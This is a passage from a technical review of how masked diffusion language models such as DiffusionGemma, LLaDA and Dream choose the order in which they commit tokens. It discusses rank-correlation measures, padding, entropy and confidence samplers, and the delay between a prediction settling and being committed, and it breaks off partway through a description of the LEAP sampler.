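Five of the six tasks show a moderate left-to-right tendency. HumanEval and GSM8K have the same share of untied pairs in left-to-right order, but HumanEval has a lower tau-b because more of its pairs are tied. The averages in the table imply that the share of discordant pairs ranges from 9% to 21% across the tasks, close to the 8.6% to 20.8% that the paper reports.

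On GSM8K, ties inside the batches would alone lower tau-b only from 1 to 0.85. The rest of the drop, to 0.51, comes from pairs that the sampler accepted in the opposite order. Asaria and colleagues attribute the low values mainly to unresolved order inside the batches, which therefore can't be right for GSM8K. On open-ended instructions, ties account for even less of the drop.

The batches were also uneven. Open-ended responses took 17.1 passes on average, with 12.6 new tokens per pass. Equal batches of that size would tie about 5% of the pairs, but 11% were tied.

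The left-to-right tendency must come from DiffusionGemma's predictions, because its sampler ranks all 256 positions by entropy alone. The tendency has at least two plausible causes. DiffusionGemma started as Gemma 4, which had learned to write from left to right. The prompt is also to the left of the canvas, so the first positions have known text next to them, and Chen, Fang and colleagues had already seen confidence spread from existing text in LLaDA.

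JSON is the exception, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.086 to about zero. Asaria and colleagues call its order approximately independent of position. Because 72% of the pairs are tied, there is little order to measure. The remaining pairs could follow a regular pattern that tau-b would miss, such as punctuation before values.

The intervals come from resampling whole prompts, each with its five seeds, because five responses to the same prompt are not independent. The interval for HumanEval is 0.318 to 0.527, so the study can't reliably rank most of the tasks, though it does clearly separate JSON from the rest.

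### The withdrawn 16-token block

From an earlier run with two seeds, the same researchers concluded that DiffusionGemma works block by block, with a natural block size of 16 tokens. They withdrew this claim after two further checks.

For the first check, they divided each response into bins of adjacent tokens, gave each bin the pass in which the sampler accepted its earliest token, and calculated tau-b between the bins' passes and their positions. On GSM8K the result depended on the width of the bins:

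| Tokens per bin | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-b between bins | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

Tau-b rises smoothly as the bins widen, whereas a natural block of 16 tokens should produce a jump at that width. Wider bins hide more of the disorder inside them, so any process with a weak left-to-right trend and a lot of local variation would produce the same kind of curve. The widest bins also leave few comparisons, since a 256-token canvas contains only four bins of 64, or six pairs. A figure such as "91% sequential" would therefore depend on the bin width as much as on the model.

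As a second check, Asaria and colleagues calculated tau-b for an artificial control record that fills the text from left to right in blocks of 16 tokens, with all tokens in a block tied. The control scored 0.94 to 0.96 on four of the tasks, far above the real order's score.

The control works badly on short texts. On factual questions it scored only 0.41, below the real order's 0.46. Those responses average about 19 tokens, so one or two blocks cover the whole text and most of the control's pairs are tied. A better comparison would keep the batch sizes of each real run and rearrange the batches from left to right. The table's column of highest possible values approximates this comparison, and the real order scores well below it on every task.

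### Padding and undone acceptances

Padding made tau strongly negative when Asaria and colleagues first calculated it over the whole canvas. The sampler accepts the end-of-text tokens very early, and they all come after the response, so tau was about −0.9, as if DiffusionGemma wrote from right to left.

This effect can be strong. Suppose a sampler accepts 156 padding positions in its first pass, then the 100 tokens of the response in four left-to-right batches of 25. Tau-b is 0.87 for the response alone but −0.47 for the whole canvas, because every pair of a padding token and a text token is discordant. Researchers who measure commitment order therefore have to state whether they count padding.

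Another complication is that DiffusionGemma can reverse its acceptance of a position in a later pass. The researchers describe such positions as masked again, but the documentation for SGLang, a program for serving language models, confirms that the model has no mask token. The 600 generations contained 4,524 reversals, an average of 7.5 per generation. The median was 2, so a minority of generations accounted for most of the reversals, and 220 generations had none.

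The order in the table is therefore the order of first acceptance. As a check, the researchers recalculated tau-b using only the generations without reversals. It rose from 0.51 to 0.58 on GSM8K, fell from 0.43 to 0.39 on HumanEval, and hardly changed on factual questions.

This is reassuring, but those generations may differ from the others in length or difficulty. A direct test would compare first and last acceptance in the same 600 generations. Another limitation is that the logger recorded positions but not whether the accepted tokens survived. According to vLLM, the finished text consists of the network's last top predictions, so a token accepted early might not appear in the response.

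### Entropy at acceptance and correct answers

Asaria and colleagues also asked whether the network was more certain when its answer was right. They combined the entropies at acceptance into one score per response and calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct response has lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Correct responses | AUROC | 95% interval | Correct, lowest third of entropy | Middle third | Highest third |
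|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76% | 0.749 | 0.602–0.879 | 100% | 67% | 62% |
| Factual questions | 91% | 0.471 | 0.383–0.544 | 88% | 94% | 91% |

Low entropy was a useful sign of a correct answer on math, where every response in the lowest-entropy third was right, but it didn't help on factual questions. This may be because calculation errors come with high entropy in the intermediate steps, whereas a network that has learned a wrong fact can output it with low entropy.

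The study is too small to establish that difference. It contains 9 wrong factual responses, which could come from as few as two questions, since each question was run five times. The 24 wrong GSM8K responses come from at least five problems.

Pooling the tasks gives a misleading AUROC of 0.437, which seems to suggest that the model is more often wrong when it is more certain. The tasks differ in both accuracy and typical entropy. If responses to an easy task tend to have higher entropy than responses to a hard one, the pooled AUROC can fall below 0.5 even though low entropy predicts correct responses within the hard task. This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are merged.

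The entropy at acceptance is also a separate measurement from the order. A record that lists only positions and passes would not contain it.

### Whether acceptances fall far inside the limit

The average entropy at acceptance was between 0.002 and 0.012 nats, depending on the task. Asaria and colleagues compare this with the sampler's limit of 0.1 and conclude that DiffusionGemma accepts tokens only when it is far more certain than the rule requires.

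This doesn't follow if the limit covers the whole batch, as Google describes it, rather than each token. Twenty tokens at 0.005 nats each use up the limit, and the rule then allows one more because it doesn't count the largest entropy. At 0.012 nats each, the limit allows about nine tokens, and at 0.002 nats about 51.

The measured batches average 5.8 to 25.5 new tokens, which is of the same order. These averages exclude much of what counts against the sampler's budget, namely padding and all the positions it accepts again. The rule therefore allows any large batch only if its entropies are low, and the sampler may be using most of its budget in every pass. Checking this would require a log of the summed entropy per pass, which the study does not report.

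When the budget is nearly full, a token may be accepted late only because there was no room for it earlier. If the budget were far from full, a late acceptance would mean that the network had been uncertain about that token until then.

### Order and parallelism across many tasks

*Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Zhong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of eight diffusion models on 58 benchmarks. Its analysis of order concentrates on LLaDA2-flash, a 100-billion-parameter model that commits tokens above a confidence threshold, block by block. The paper calculates tau inside each block, which removes the left-to-right order that the blocks impose, and measures parallelism as the average number of tokens per pass, counting only passes that commit something.

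Zhong and colleagues' version of tau divides C − D by the number of all pairs without adjusting for ties, so parallelism alone lowers it. If a sampler fills a block of 32 positions strictly from left to right, tau is 0.77 with four equal batches, 0.52 with two, and 0 with one. They criticize an earlier measure for mixing order with parallelism, but their own doesn't separate the two completely.

Tau was above 0.8 on math, reasoning and code. This is strong evidence of a left-to-right tendency, since ties could only have lowered the value. A tau above 0.8 also implies that fewer than 20% of pairs were tied and fewer than 10% were discordant. DiffusionGemma scores about 0.43 on GSM8K by the same unadjusted measure, though over a whole canvas and with much larger batches.

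Tau was lower on language understanding and on agent tasks, in which the model calls software tools. Zhong and colleagues interpret this as the model composing text more globally. But agent tasks also had high parallelism, so at least part of the difference could come from ties between tokens committed in the same pass. Ties could also explain at least part of the drop in responses that got stuck repeating themselves, where tau was close to zero. The model committed five to seven times as many tokens per pass in those responses, and batches that large should bring tau close to zero even if the model still went from left to right.

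In every domain, tau also dropped in the last block of the response, where the model wrote the end-of-text token first and then filled in the words before it. Zhong and colleagues call this a strategy, while Asaria and colleagues treat the same kind of early padding as an artifact and remove it. Both choices are reasonable, because an early end-of-text token reveals little about the content but fixes how much room is left for it.

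Tau also dipped at transitions, such as the step from reasoning to the final answer or from one answer option to the next. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the model commits markers there out of order to plan the layout of the following text. But their case descriptions repeatedly mention that parallelism was highest at these points, so ties may account for the dips, and the evidence for planning is weak.

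The tokens that LLaDA2-flash most often committed together were line breaks, punctuation, JSON delimiters, formatting symbols and stock phrases, all of which are easy to predict from the surrounding text. The model committed more tokens per pass in correct responses than in incorrect ones. In knowledge and math tasks, the number rose steadily through correct responses but stayed flat in incorrect ones.

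Under a threshold rule, larger batches mean that more predictions have reached high confidence, so the finding agrees with the entropy result for DiffusionGemma on GSM8K. Here the information is in the commitment record itself, where anyone can read the batch sizes. The finding doesn't show that confidence produces correct answers, because easy problems are likely to give both larger batches and more correct responses, and the comparison doesn't hold difficulty constant.

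### Easy Sudoku cells first

Sudoku is a useful test because the order in which a person would fill in the cells is unrelated to their left-to-right order. Zhong and colleagues generated 150 puzzles and asked the models to print the completed grid without any working. On 100 test puzzles, LLaDA2-flash scored 78 without special training, and an autoregressive model with 80 billion parameters scored 63. Dream scored 80 after ten rounds of training on the other 50 puzzles, while the autoregressive Qwen3-8B scored 55 after fifty rounds.

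Zhong and colleagues report that the diffusion models filled the easy cells first and used them to work out the harder ones. Part of this follows from the sampler, which commits the most confident predictions first, since a competent network will be most confident about a cell that allows only one digit. But the sampler doesn't make the network's confidence follow the difficulty of the cells, so in this case the order does reflect something the network computed about the puzzle.

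It isn't necessarily the best order for solving the puzzle, since Hong and colleagues raised Sudoku accuracy with a trained policy that changed only the order.

### Which kinds of words come first

Zhong and colleagues labeled the words in LLaDA2-flash's responses to knowledge questions by part of speech to find out whether the model commits some kinds of words earlier than others. The average "step" was 3.3 for numbers, 3.6 for proper nouns, 4.6 for punctuation, 4.8 for other nouns, 5.6 for verbs and 6.3 for adjectives. They conclude that the model first builds the structure of a text and then adds the details.

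The paper is unclear about what these numbers measure. The text treats a step as a decoding pass, but the table note defines it as the word's position within its block. Averages between 2 and 7 seem too low for positions in blocks of 32 tokens or more, so they are probably passes. Even then, the comparison needs a baseline, because any model that tends to commit words from left to right would produce a low average for a kind of word that often appears near the start of a block.

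*What Gets Unmasked First?* (Wang, Devasier and Li, 2026) included such a baseline. The researchers gave models a list of facts, such as the name of an airfield, the city it serves and its elevation, and asked for a sentence that states them all. LLaDA and Dream committed one token per pass, so no two tokens tied in the order. The researchers scaled the time of each commitment from 0 for the first pass to 1 for the last, and sorted the tokens by type. The baseline was LLaMA 3.3, an autoregressive model, which commits tokens in the order they appear in the text.

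| Average time of commitment | LLaMA 3.3 (left to right) | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities (names, dates, numbers) | 0.474 | 0.385 | 0.423 |
| Function words ("the", "of") | 0.501 | 0.576 | 0.613 |
| Words for relations ("serves") | 0.508 | 0.597 | 0.655 |
| Punctuation | 0.609 | 0.631 | 0.616 |

In left-to-right text, names come before relations by 0.03. The gap in commitment order is 0.21 in LLaDA and 0.23 in Dream, so English word order explains only a small part of the tendency to commit names first. LLaDA also committed names first on a second set of facts, from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

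Wang and colleagues add that LLaDA commits punctuation last. The comparison with the baseline gives less support for this, because punctuation comes almost as late in LLaMA (0.609) as in LLaDA (0.631). Full stops come late mainly because they end sentences. In Dream, punctuation comes before the words for relations.

They describe the entity-first order as a property of masked diffusion in general. A simpler explanation is that the prompt already contains the names, so the network can copy them with high confidence, while it has to choose among several ways to phrase a relation. A task whose prompt doesn't supply the names could produce a different order. Under either explanation, the record shows which parts of the sentence were easy for the network to determine from the prompt.

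The order changed when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA on example sentences. The average time at which the model committed the first full stop fell from 0.720 to 0.385, and the share of content words committed before it fell from 61% to 18%. The model had learned to set where the sentence ended before choosing most of its content words. If the space was too short, the model left out facts, and if it was too long, the model sometimes invented them.

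To correct this without changing the network, they multiplied the confidence of full stops and end markers by a constant λ below 1 before the sampler ranked the blanks.

| Fine-tuned LLaDA | First full stop | Content committed before it | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (no change) | 0.385 | 17.8% | 44.3 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.436 | 64.9% | 47.2 |
| λ = 0.25 | 0.607 | 89.9% | 45.0 |

BLEU-4 measures how closely the wording matches reference sentences. The paper's main comparison lists 53.7 instead of 47.2 for λ = 0.5, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. The effect on the order is much clearer, as one constant in the sampler raised the share of content committed before the first full stop fivefold, to well above its level before fine-tuning.

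## How the order changes when only the sampler changes

Wang and colleagues changed the order in which LLaDA commits tokens by applying a constant to full stops, without changing the model's weights. More generally, one can test the sampler's effect by running the same model on the same prompt with two different samplers and comparing the orders of commitment. Any differences can't be due to the model alone. Features common to both orders may come from the model, but they may also arise because both samplers rank blanks by confidence or work in the same blocks.

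### Equal accuracy, different order

Jazbec and colleagues compared two samplers on 100 GSM8K problems, using LLaDA with a canvas of 256 positions. One sampler was Fast-dLLM with a threshold of 0.9, and the other was a policy they had trained by reinforcement learning with α = 0.3. When decoding in blocks of 32 positions, the two were almost equally accurate and fast.

Fast-dLLM commits about 65% of tokens in the same pass as their right-hand neighbor, compared with about 20% for the policy. Fast-dLLM takes about 17 passes to fill the first block and steadily fewer for later ones, down to about 4 for the last, while the policy takes about 10 for every block. The within-block rank correlation between the two orders falls across the canvas, reaching about zero in the last block.

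The policy gets equally good answers from LLaDA without settling whole phrases at once or using most of the computation at the start of a response, so neither pattern in the Fast-dLLM records is a fixed property of the network. The falling number of passes does show that more of the network's predictions clear 0.9 once it has more text as context, but not that the first block needs 17 passes.

The policy's commitments aren't randomly scattered either. If a sampler filled a block of 32 tokens in ten equal batches of random positions, a token would share a batch with its right-hand neighbor about 7% of the time. Some of the gap between 20% and 65% probably comes from padding, because Fast-dLLM fills the blanks after the end of a response more quickly than the policy, which sometimes spreads them over several passes.

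### Three orders from one model

Without blocks, the accuracies separate as well, with Fast-dLLM far behind the policy and the policy behind its version trained with expert steering. Jazbec and colleagues found three different orders:

- Fast-dLLM often fills the canvas from right to left.
- The ordinary policy shows almost no spatial pattern.
- The steered policy goes roughly from left to right.

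The rank correlation with Fast-dLLM's order is 0.26 ± 0.21 for the ordinary policy and −0.24 ± 0.51 for the steered one. The correlation between two unrelated orders of 256 positions would rarely be more than about 0.13 from zero, so an average of 0.26 indicates a weak but real resemblance. If the ± values are standard deviations over the 100 responses, as they presumably are, the steered policy's order correlates positively with Fast-dLLM's on many problems and negatively on others.

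"Left to right" also describes only the overall trend. In one printed response about water balloons, the steered policy committed one digit of the final boxed answer two passes before it wrote the whole line "300 − 12 = 288" in a single pass.

None of these three directions can be *the* order in which LLaDA settles a GSM8K solution, because the network was the same each time and only the procedure for choosing blanks differed. The three samplers also produced different texts, which weakens this conclusion.

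### Why the end of the canvas fills first

Jazbec and colleagues suspect that the right-to-left order comes from the end-of-text padding in LLaDA's instruction tuning, which counted toward the training loss like any other text.

*Rainbow Padding* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) explains how end-of-text padding affects generation. Most training responses are much shorter than the maximum length, so late positions nearly always contain an end-of-text token. A network trained to match those frequencies gives the token a probability close to 1 at the end of the canvas before it has written anything. A confidence-based sampler therefore commits the token there first. This makes end-of-text tokens more likely at earlier positions, including ones ten places to the left, so the padding spreads backward.

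A longer canvas makes this worse. When asked for a recursive factorial function, LLaDA wrote one on a canvas of 128 positions, but on 1,024 positions it wrote "Sure," followed by end-of-text tokens.

Yao traced a small version of this cascade in LLaDA-2.1-mini, inside a single block of 32 positions with one commitment per pass. After committing three ordinary tokens from left to right, the sampler committed an end-of-text token at the far right of the block with a confidence of 0.50. The model's confidence in the same token at neighboring positions then rose to between 0.85 and 0.97, and the sampler filled seventeen positions from right to left before returning to the middle. Most of that run was logged as nearly certain, although it all followed from the commitment made at 0.50.

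Without the end-of-text tokens, the same model's order is much closer to left-to-right. In the first block, the rank correlation with strict left-to-right order was 0.89 when the sampler ranked blanks by confidence and 0.81 when it ranked them by margin. Yao attributes this to locality, since the blank next to existing text usually has the most informative context. A single record can therefore show content filled in from left to right and padding from right to left, and a correlation over the whole canvas would mix the two.

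Kim, Jeon and colleagues tested the padding explanation by changing the training and leaving the sampler alone. They fine-tuned LLaDA's base model twice on the same half a million examples. One version used end-of-text tokens as padding. The other had a single end-of-text token after each response, followed by a repeating cycle of seven different padding tokens, so that no single token dominated the end of the canvas. These are the GSM8K results on a canvas of 1,024:

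| Padding in training | No blocks | Average response | 16 blocks | Average response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-of-text tokens | 40.2% | 11 tokens | 76.5% | 119 tokens |
| Cycle of seven tokens | 79.6% | 116 tokens | 78.0% | 116 tokens |

With the new padding, the model no longer needs blocks. This supports the explanation, although the table measures length and accuracy, not order. *BackPlay* (2026) gives the same diagnosis for LLaDA and uses a simpler remedy, in which training hides only the first 16 padding tokens after each response.

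The right-to-left order thus comes from both the network's weights, which produce the inflated confidences, and the sampler, which uses them to choose what to unmask next. The steered policy receives the same inflated confidences but doesn't follow the order they imply.

Some researchers change the sampler instead, by lowering the confidence of end-of-text tokens. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) does this by default in its experiments on LLaDA and Dream. Kim, Jeon and colleagues found that this adjustment can make the model write past the natural end of its response and solve the same problem several times. It also affects the order, so anyone publishing a commitment record should report it.

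### Blocks, temperature and top-p

He and colleagues printed traces of runs in which they switched a single setting on or off. All the runs use the first GSM8K problem, a canvas of 256 and one commitment per pass.

He and colleagues compared LLaDA with blocks of 32 and with no blocks, always committing the most confident prediction. With blocks, the order is a clean diagonal from left to right. Without them, it is still broadly left to right, but the second half of the canvas contains scattered late commitments, and stretches of arithmetic stay blank while the sampler fills the text around them. He and colleagues conclude that the blocks, rather than the confidence rule, enforce the order. The blocks do account for how clean the diagonal is, but some of the left-to-right trend remains without them.

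Across many GSM8K responses, LLaDA's sampler without blocks tends to fill both ends of the canvas early and the middle last. Jazbec and colleagues saw mostly right-to-left filling with a similar setup. The two groups used different prompts and asked for the final answer in different formats, which may matter a good deal. With a 0.9 threshold and no blocks, LLaDA scored 54.6% in one study and 33.0% in the other. A comparison of samplers is therefore only meaningful if the prompts are identical, including their formatting instructions.

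Dream has no blocks by default. Its standard sampler applies a temperature of 0.1 to each prediction, which raises every probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. It then applies top-p truncation at 0.9, which keeps only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, and commits the position with the lowest entropy. With these settings, Dream generated text roughly from left to right. When He and colleagues set the temperature to zero and removed the truncation, the order reversed. The sampler committed end-of-text tokens from the right, which left room for an answer of only three tokens.

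The two operations can erase large differences in confidence between blanks. Suppose a blank has two candidates with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an entropy of 0.67 nats. Raising both to the tenth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.983 and 0.017. The truncation then removes the second candidate, so the entropy drops to zero. The same happens to any blank with two candidates if one is at least 1.25 times as probable as the other. An end-of-text token at 0.999 would rank far ahead of this blank on the raw predictions, but the two tie after both operations.

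The sampler then has to break many such ties. He and colleagues don't explain how Dream's code does this, but if it takes the leftmost position, some of the left-to-right order would come from tie-breaking. They recommend calculating the entropy from the same adjusted prediction that the sampler draws the token from. This prevents the early padding but discards most of the information about the network's confidence.

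This example covers only one problem, and the two settings produced different texts as well as different orders. Still, the accuracy results suggest that early padding is common in Dream. Dream scored 35.6% on GSM8K when the sampler committed every prediction above 0.9 without blocks, compared with 81.7% in blocks of 32.

*DiffuCoder*, which studies a diffusion model for code, also reports that a higher temperature varies both the tokens the model chooses and the order in which it commits them. Each random draw changes the context for the next pass, which changes how the model ranks the remaining blanks.

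### What each rule allows a reader to infer

A commitment record lists only the pass on which each position was committed, so readers need to know the rule that produced it to tell what it shows about the network's predictions. The table covers ordinary commitments but not fallbacks.

| Rule | What a commitment after pass t implies |
|---|---|
| Fixed number k per pass | The token was among the k highest-scoring blanks open to the sampler. |
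| Confidence threshold of 0.9 | Its confidence was at least 0.9 at pass t. It was below 0.9 at pass t − 1 if its block was already open. |
| Entropy budget γ | It ranked ahead of every open blank the sampler left. The entropies in its batch, without the largest, total at most γ. |
| Policy with random draws | The policy gave it some chance of being committed. |
| Random or strict left-to-right order | Nothing about the prediction. |

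The threshold rule is the most informative. Suppose the first block covers positions 1 to 32 and takes 17 passes, so the second block opens at pass 18. If the sampler commits position 45 after pass 21, along with other tokens, the confidence at that position was below 0.9 at passes 18, 19 and 20, and at least 0.9 at pass 21. If it commits position 40 after pass 18, we know only that the confidence had reached 0.9 by then. It could have been 0.99 since pass 1.

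The network had the same weights and prompt at passes 20 and 21, and the only new input was the batch that the sampler committed in between. If no cache was in use, that batch as a whole must have pushed the confidence at position 45 over the threshold. The record doesn't show which token in the batch was responsible or whether the rise was large. The confidence could have risen from 0.89 to 0.91, with the same top prediction throughout.

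Fallbacks weaken this reading only for batches of one. A token committed alone was the most confident blank in its block, and every other blank there was below the threshold, but the token itself may not have reached 0.9. Samplers that lower the threshold as they go, such as CadLLM, need even more care, because a token can pass the threshold without any rise in its confidence.

Under an entropy budget, we can't put an upper limit on the uncertainty of any particular token, because the record doesn't show which token in the batch was exempt from the budget. But we know the entropies in the batch, including the largest, total more than γ. Otherwise the next token would have fit within the budget, and the sampler would have added it.

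For a batch of one, that total is the entropy of a single token. So with γ = 0.1, a token that EB-Sampler commits alone had an entropy above 0.1 nats, unless it was the last blank in its block. If all the remaining probability belonged to one alternative, the token's confidence was at most about 0.98. A lone commitment is therefore a sign of relative uncertainty under EB-Sampler, whereas under the threshold rule the token might have a confidence of 0.999 and be the only one that qualified.

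The policy of Jazbec and colleagues chooses positions by random draws, so its commitments give no bound on confidence. Running the sampler many times from the same canvas would measure only how likely the policy was to choose a position. Policies that apply a cutoff to a learned score, such as the OnTrack policy of Sakurai and colleagues, remove the random draw. A commitment then means that the score passed the cutoff, but the score estimates whether committing is safe, not confidence.

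### Why the order isn't just noise

A random order is an artifact of the sampler and should be ignored. An order based on confidence or entropy also depends on the sampler, but it shouldn't be dismissed entirely, because the rule uses numbers the network calculated from the prompt and the canvas. If those numbers depend on the problem, the order will too.

In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote arithmetic problems with four levels of difficulty, hid the values of the variables in distracting text, and asked LLaDA to print the answer before the reasoning. They generated responses with two samplers, one that always committed the most confident token and one that committed tokens strictly from left to right. The table gives the average pass, out of 256, by which each sampler had committed the whole answer.

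| Formula | Strict left to right | Most confident first |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y + Z | 10.0 | 10.1 |
| X + Y − Z | 10.1 | 12.8 |
| (X + Y) × Z | 11.9 | 63.1 |
| (X − Y × Z) × W | 13.4 | 203.1 |

With the confidence rule, the model commits to the answer later as the formula gets harder. The timing barely changes with the left-to-right rule, rising from 10.0 to 13.4, probably only because the harder answers are a few tokens longer. Answer length therefore can't explain much of the 193-pass delay under the confidence rule. The average confidence of the answer tokens also fell, from about 0.99 at the easiest level to about 0.55 at the hardest.

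The same network produced both columns, and only one contains information about difficulty. A reader who knows the sampler ranked tokens by confidence can therefore learn something from a late answer. But the figure of 203 doesn't mean that LLaDA finished the calculation at pass 203, because it also depends on how many easier tokens the sampler committed first. A late commitment doesn't mean that the extra passes helped, either. In Yu and colleagues' analysis of the hardest level, only one answer was correct.

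Confidence-based orders also fail to show when a model has predicted a token but not its position, which *From Interface to Inference* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) calls positional uncertainty. For example, a model may predict that a Python function needs a final "return False" but not which line it will go on. Suppose it gives "return" a probability of 0.3 at each of three positions. These add up to 0.9, but a sampler with a threshold of 0.9 commits none of them because it checks each position separately. The sampler fills in blanks next to existing text instead, so the return statement appears late in the record even though the model predicted it from the start.

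To measure this, Kim, Kim and colleagues add up a token's probability over all the blanks and calculate the largest share that falls on any one of them. In the example, the total is 0.9 and the largest share is one third. A high total with a low largest share indicates that the model can predict the token but not its position. They argue that this uncertainty about position pushes confidence-based samplers toward left-to-right order in code, where the order of the lines often isn't fixed in advance.

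They also tested how much the choice of sampler changes the finished program. For Dream and several related code models, they generated 32 programs per problem strictly from left to right, and one with each of three rules based on confidence, margin or entropy. They then parsed the programs into syntax trees and compared each rule's program with its closest match among the 32. The three rules produced programs much closer to the left-to-right ones than random order did. Switching from a confidence rule to left-to-right order therefore removes all information from the record but hardly changes the program's structure, so a large difference between two records doesn't necessarily mean that the model approached the problem differently.

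### What a decisive comparison would need

Nearly all these comparisons let each sampler generate its own text, which mixes changes in order with changes in wording. Under a different rule, different blanks are filled first, and the network then predicts different words from the partly filled text. When Kasa and colleagues changed only the rule, the wording differed on more than nine in ten problems. In the He group's Dream example, one setting produced a full solution and the other produced three tokens, so the two outputs share almost no text whose order could be compared.

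The way around this is to fix the finished text beforehand. At each pass, the network makes its predictions and the sampler chooses positions as usual, but the experimenter writes the tokens of the fixed text there, whatever the network predicted. Two samplers then give two orders for the same words. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, set out the mathematics of this procedure, known as teacher forcing. For a text x and an order σ = (i₁, …, iₙ), they score the order by

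log p(x | σ) = Σ log p(x at position iₜ | prompt and the tokens at i₁, …, iₜ₋₁)

The sum is higher when the text is easier for the network to predict in that order. Xu and colleagues use it as a reward for training a policy, which reached 91.8% accuracy on Sudoku, compared with 82.0% for the best hand-written rule. They don't use the sum to measure how far the orders of existing samplers agree.

Teacher forcing also has a weakness, because the fixed text may contain a word to which the network assigns low probability. The sampler would then choose that word's position because the network assigns high probability to a different word there. Using texts produced by each sampler in turn would show whether this matters. One could instead study only the problems where the samplers produce identical responses. Based on the figures from Kasa and colleagues, there are 115 of these, presumably among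 the easier ones.

The comparison also needs a noise floor, which is the difference between two runs of the same sampler with different random seeds. A threshold sampler that always takes the top prediction will normally repeat its order exactly, but a random policy or a sampler that draws tokens at a temperature above zero won't. Two samplers differ in a meaningful way only if their orders differ more from each other than they do between runs of either sampler. Asaria and colleagues ran several seeds per prompt but tested only one sampler.

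Yao came closest to the full experiment by scoring fixed texts under several reveal orders. But none of those orders came from a practical confidence-based sampler, and the results describe the probability of the text, not the agreement between orders. The correlations of 0.89 and 0.81 come from a separate test in which each rule generated its own text. *DLM-Scope* (2026) addresses a different question by comparing a model's internal features under random, margin-based and entropy-based orders.

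No published study appears to combine practical samplers, a fixed text and repeated seeds, so the correlation of 0.26 between Fast-dLLM and the ordinary policy is hard to interpret. Jazbec and colleagues don't report how well the ordinary policy's order correlates between two runs on the same problem. If that correlation were 0.9, the low correlation with Fast-dLLM would mostly reflect a different way of choosing tokens, but if it were 0.3, much of the disagreement could come from the ordinary policy's own random draws.

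## The delay between a prediction settling and its commitment

One way to separate the sampler's effect on commitment order from the network's is to compare samplers. Another is to log the network's predictions for masked positions and measure how long the sampler takes to commit each prediction after it settles.

A position's settling time is the first pass after which its top prediction never changes. Its delay is the number of passes from settling to commitment. In LLaDA and Dream, a filled position gets no further predictions, so it counts as settled by its commitment pass, even if it was a fallback commit at a confidence of 0.35. In the block version of RPD, He and colleagues found that 10% of commitments on GSM8K were fallbacks.

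The following constructed example shows four positions from a longer block, with the network's top prediction and confidence at each. The sampler commits a prediction once its confidence reaches 0.9 and fills other positions in the block in the meantime.

| Final token | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 | Pass 4 | Pass 5 | Settled | Committed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "which" | so, 0.50 | which, 0.93 | filled | filled | filled | 2 | 2 | 0 |
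| "leaves" | is, 0.40 | is, 0.45 | leaves, 0.95 | filled | filled | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| "12" | 12, 0.55 | 12, 0.60 | 12, 0.72 | 12, 0.84 | 12, 0.96 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| "eggs" | eggs, 0.62 | cartons, 0.41 | eggs, 0.78 | eggs, 0.97 | filled | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The number settles first, but the sampler commits it last. Of the six pairs of tokens, two have the same order in both columns, three are reversed, and one ("leaves" and "eggs") settles in the same pass. "Eggs" is the top prediction in pass 1 but doesn't settle until pass 3, because it isn't the top prediction in pass 2. A study that logs the first appearance of the final token would record pass 1 for "eggs".

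### Delays with one token per pass

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured settling times in *Accelerating Diffusion LLM Inference via Local Determinism Propagation*. They ran LLaDA on 120 prompts, 40 each from GSM8K, HumanEval and the instruction-following test IFEval, and committed one token per pass. The top prediction had settled by the first pass of the block at 45.2% of positions, and within the first quarter of the passes at 63.7%. They call the wait between settling and commitment "delayed decoding".

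Much of this delay comes from the rule that the sampler writes one token per pass. It can fill only 3% of a 32-position block in the first pass, however many predictions are ready. If the measurement used 32-position blocks, as the paper's experiments did, about 42% of positions were ready when the block opened but still had to wait.

Padding may inflate these figures. A response of 150 tokens on a canvas of 256 leaves the last three blocks empty, which is 37.5% of the positions, and the network will usually predict end-of-text tokens there from the start. Kong and colleagues don't say whether they excluded padding. He and colleagues found that confidence at the start of generation peaks near both ends of the canvas, and they attribute the peak at the far end to formatting. An average settling time over all positions therefore mixes tokens that depend on the prompt with tokens the network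 would have predicted for almost any prompt.

Kong and colleagues also found that at least 97.8% of predictions with a confidence above 0.8 matched the finished text. Predictions with somewhat lower confidence were more reliable near a token that the sampler had just committed with high confidence. Their sampler, LocalLeap, uses this pattern by lowering the confidence threshold for commitment from 0.9 to 0.75 within four positions of any prediction at 0.9 or above. On GSM8K, it took 73 passes and reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 95 passes and 78.2% for Fast-dLLM. Extending the lower threshold to the whole block reduced accuracy on HumanEval, so the extra reliability seems limited to nearby positions.

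### Delays under a confidence threshold

A confidence threshold lets any number of tokens through at once, but tokens can still take a long time to reach it. *LEAP* (Zhang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) ran LLaDA on GSM8K with a threshold of 0.9 and compared each prediction below the threshold with the token later committed at that position. More than half of the predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 already matched. At confidences of 0.6 and above, nearly all the matching predictions also stayed the same until commitment.

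Zhang and colleagues call such predictions "early correct", but they compare them with the sampler's own later output, so a wrong number that never changes counts as correct. The result shows how early the network reaches its final prediction, right or wrong.

In the pass just before commitment, about 91% of the tokens already had a probability of at least 0.3. The probabilities of the others rose from below 0.3 within a single pass, and these are the tokens whose commitment pass is most likely to coincide with a real change in the prediction.

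The difficulty for a sampler is that settling is visible only in hindsight, since a prediction that has been stable for ten passes can change in the eleventh. LEAP tries to get around this by simulating future context:

1. It collects plausible tokens for the blanks, namely those with a probability of at least 0.2 in the previous pass.
2. It appends these candidates to the input, along with a second copy of every blank in the block.
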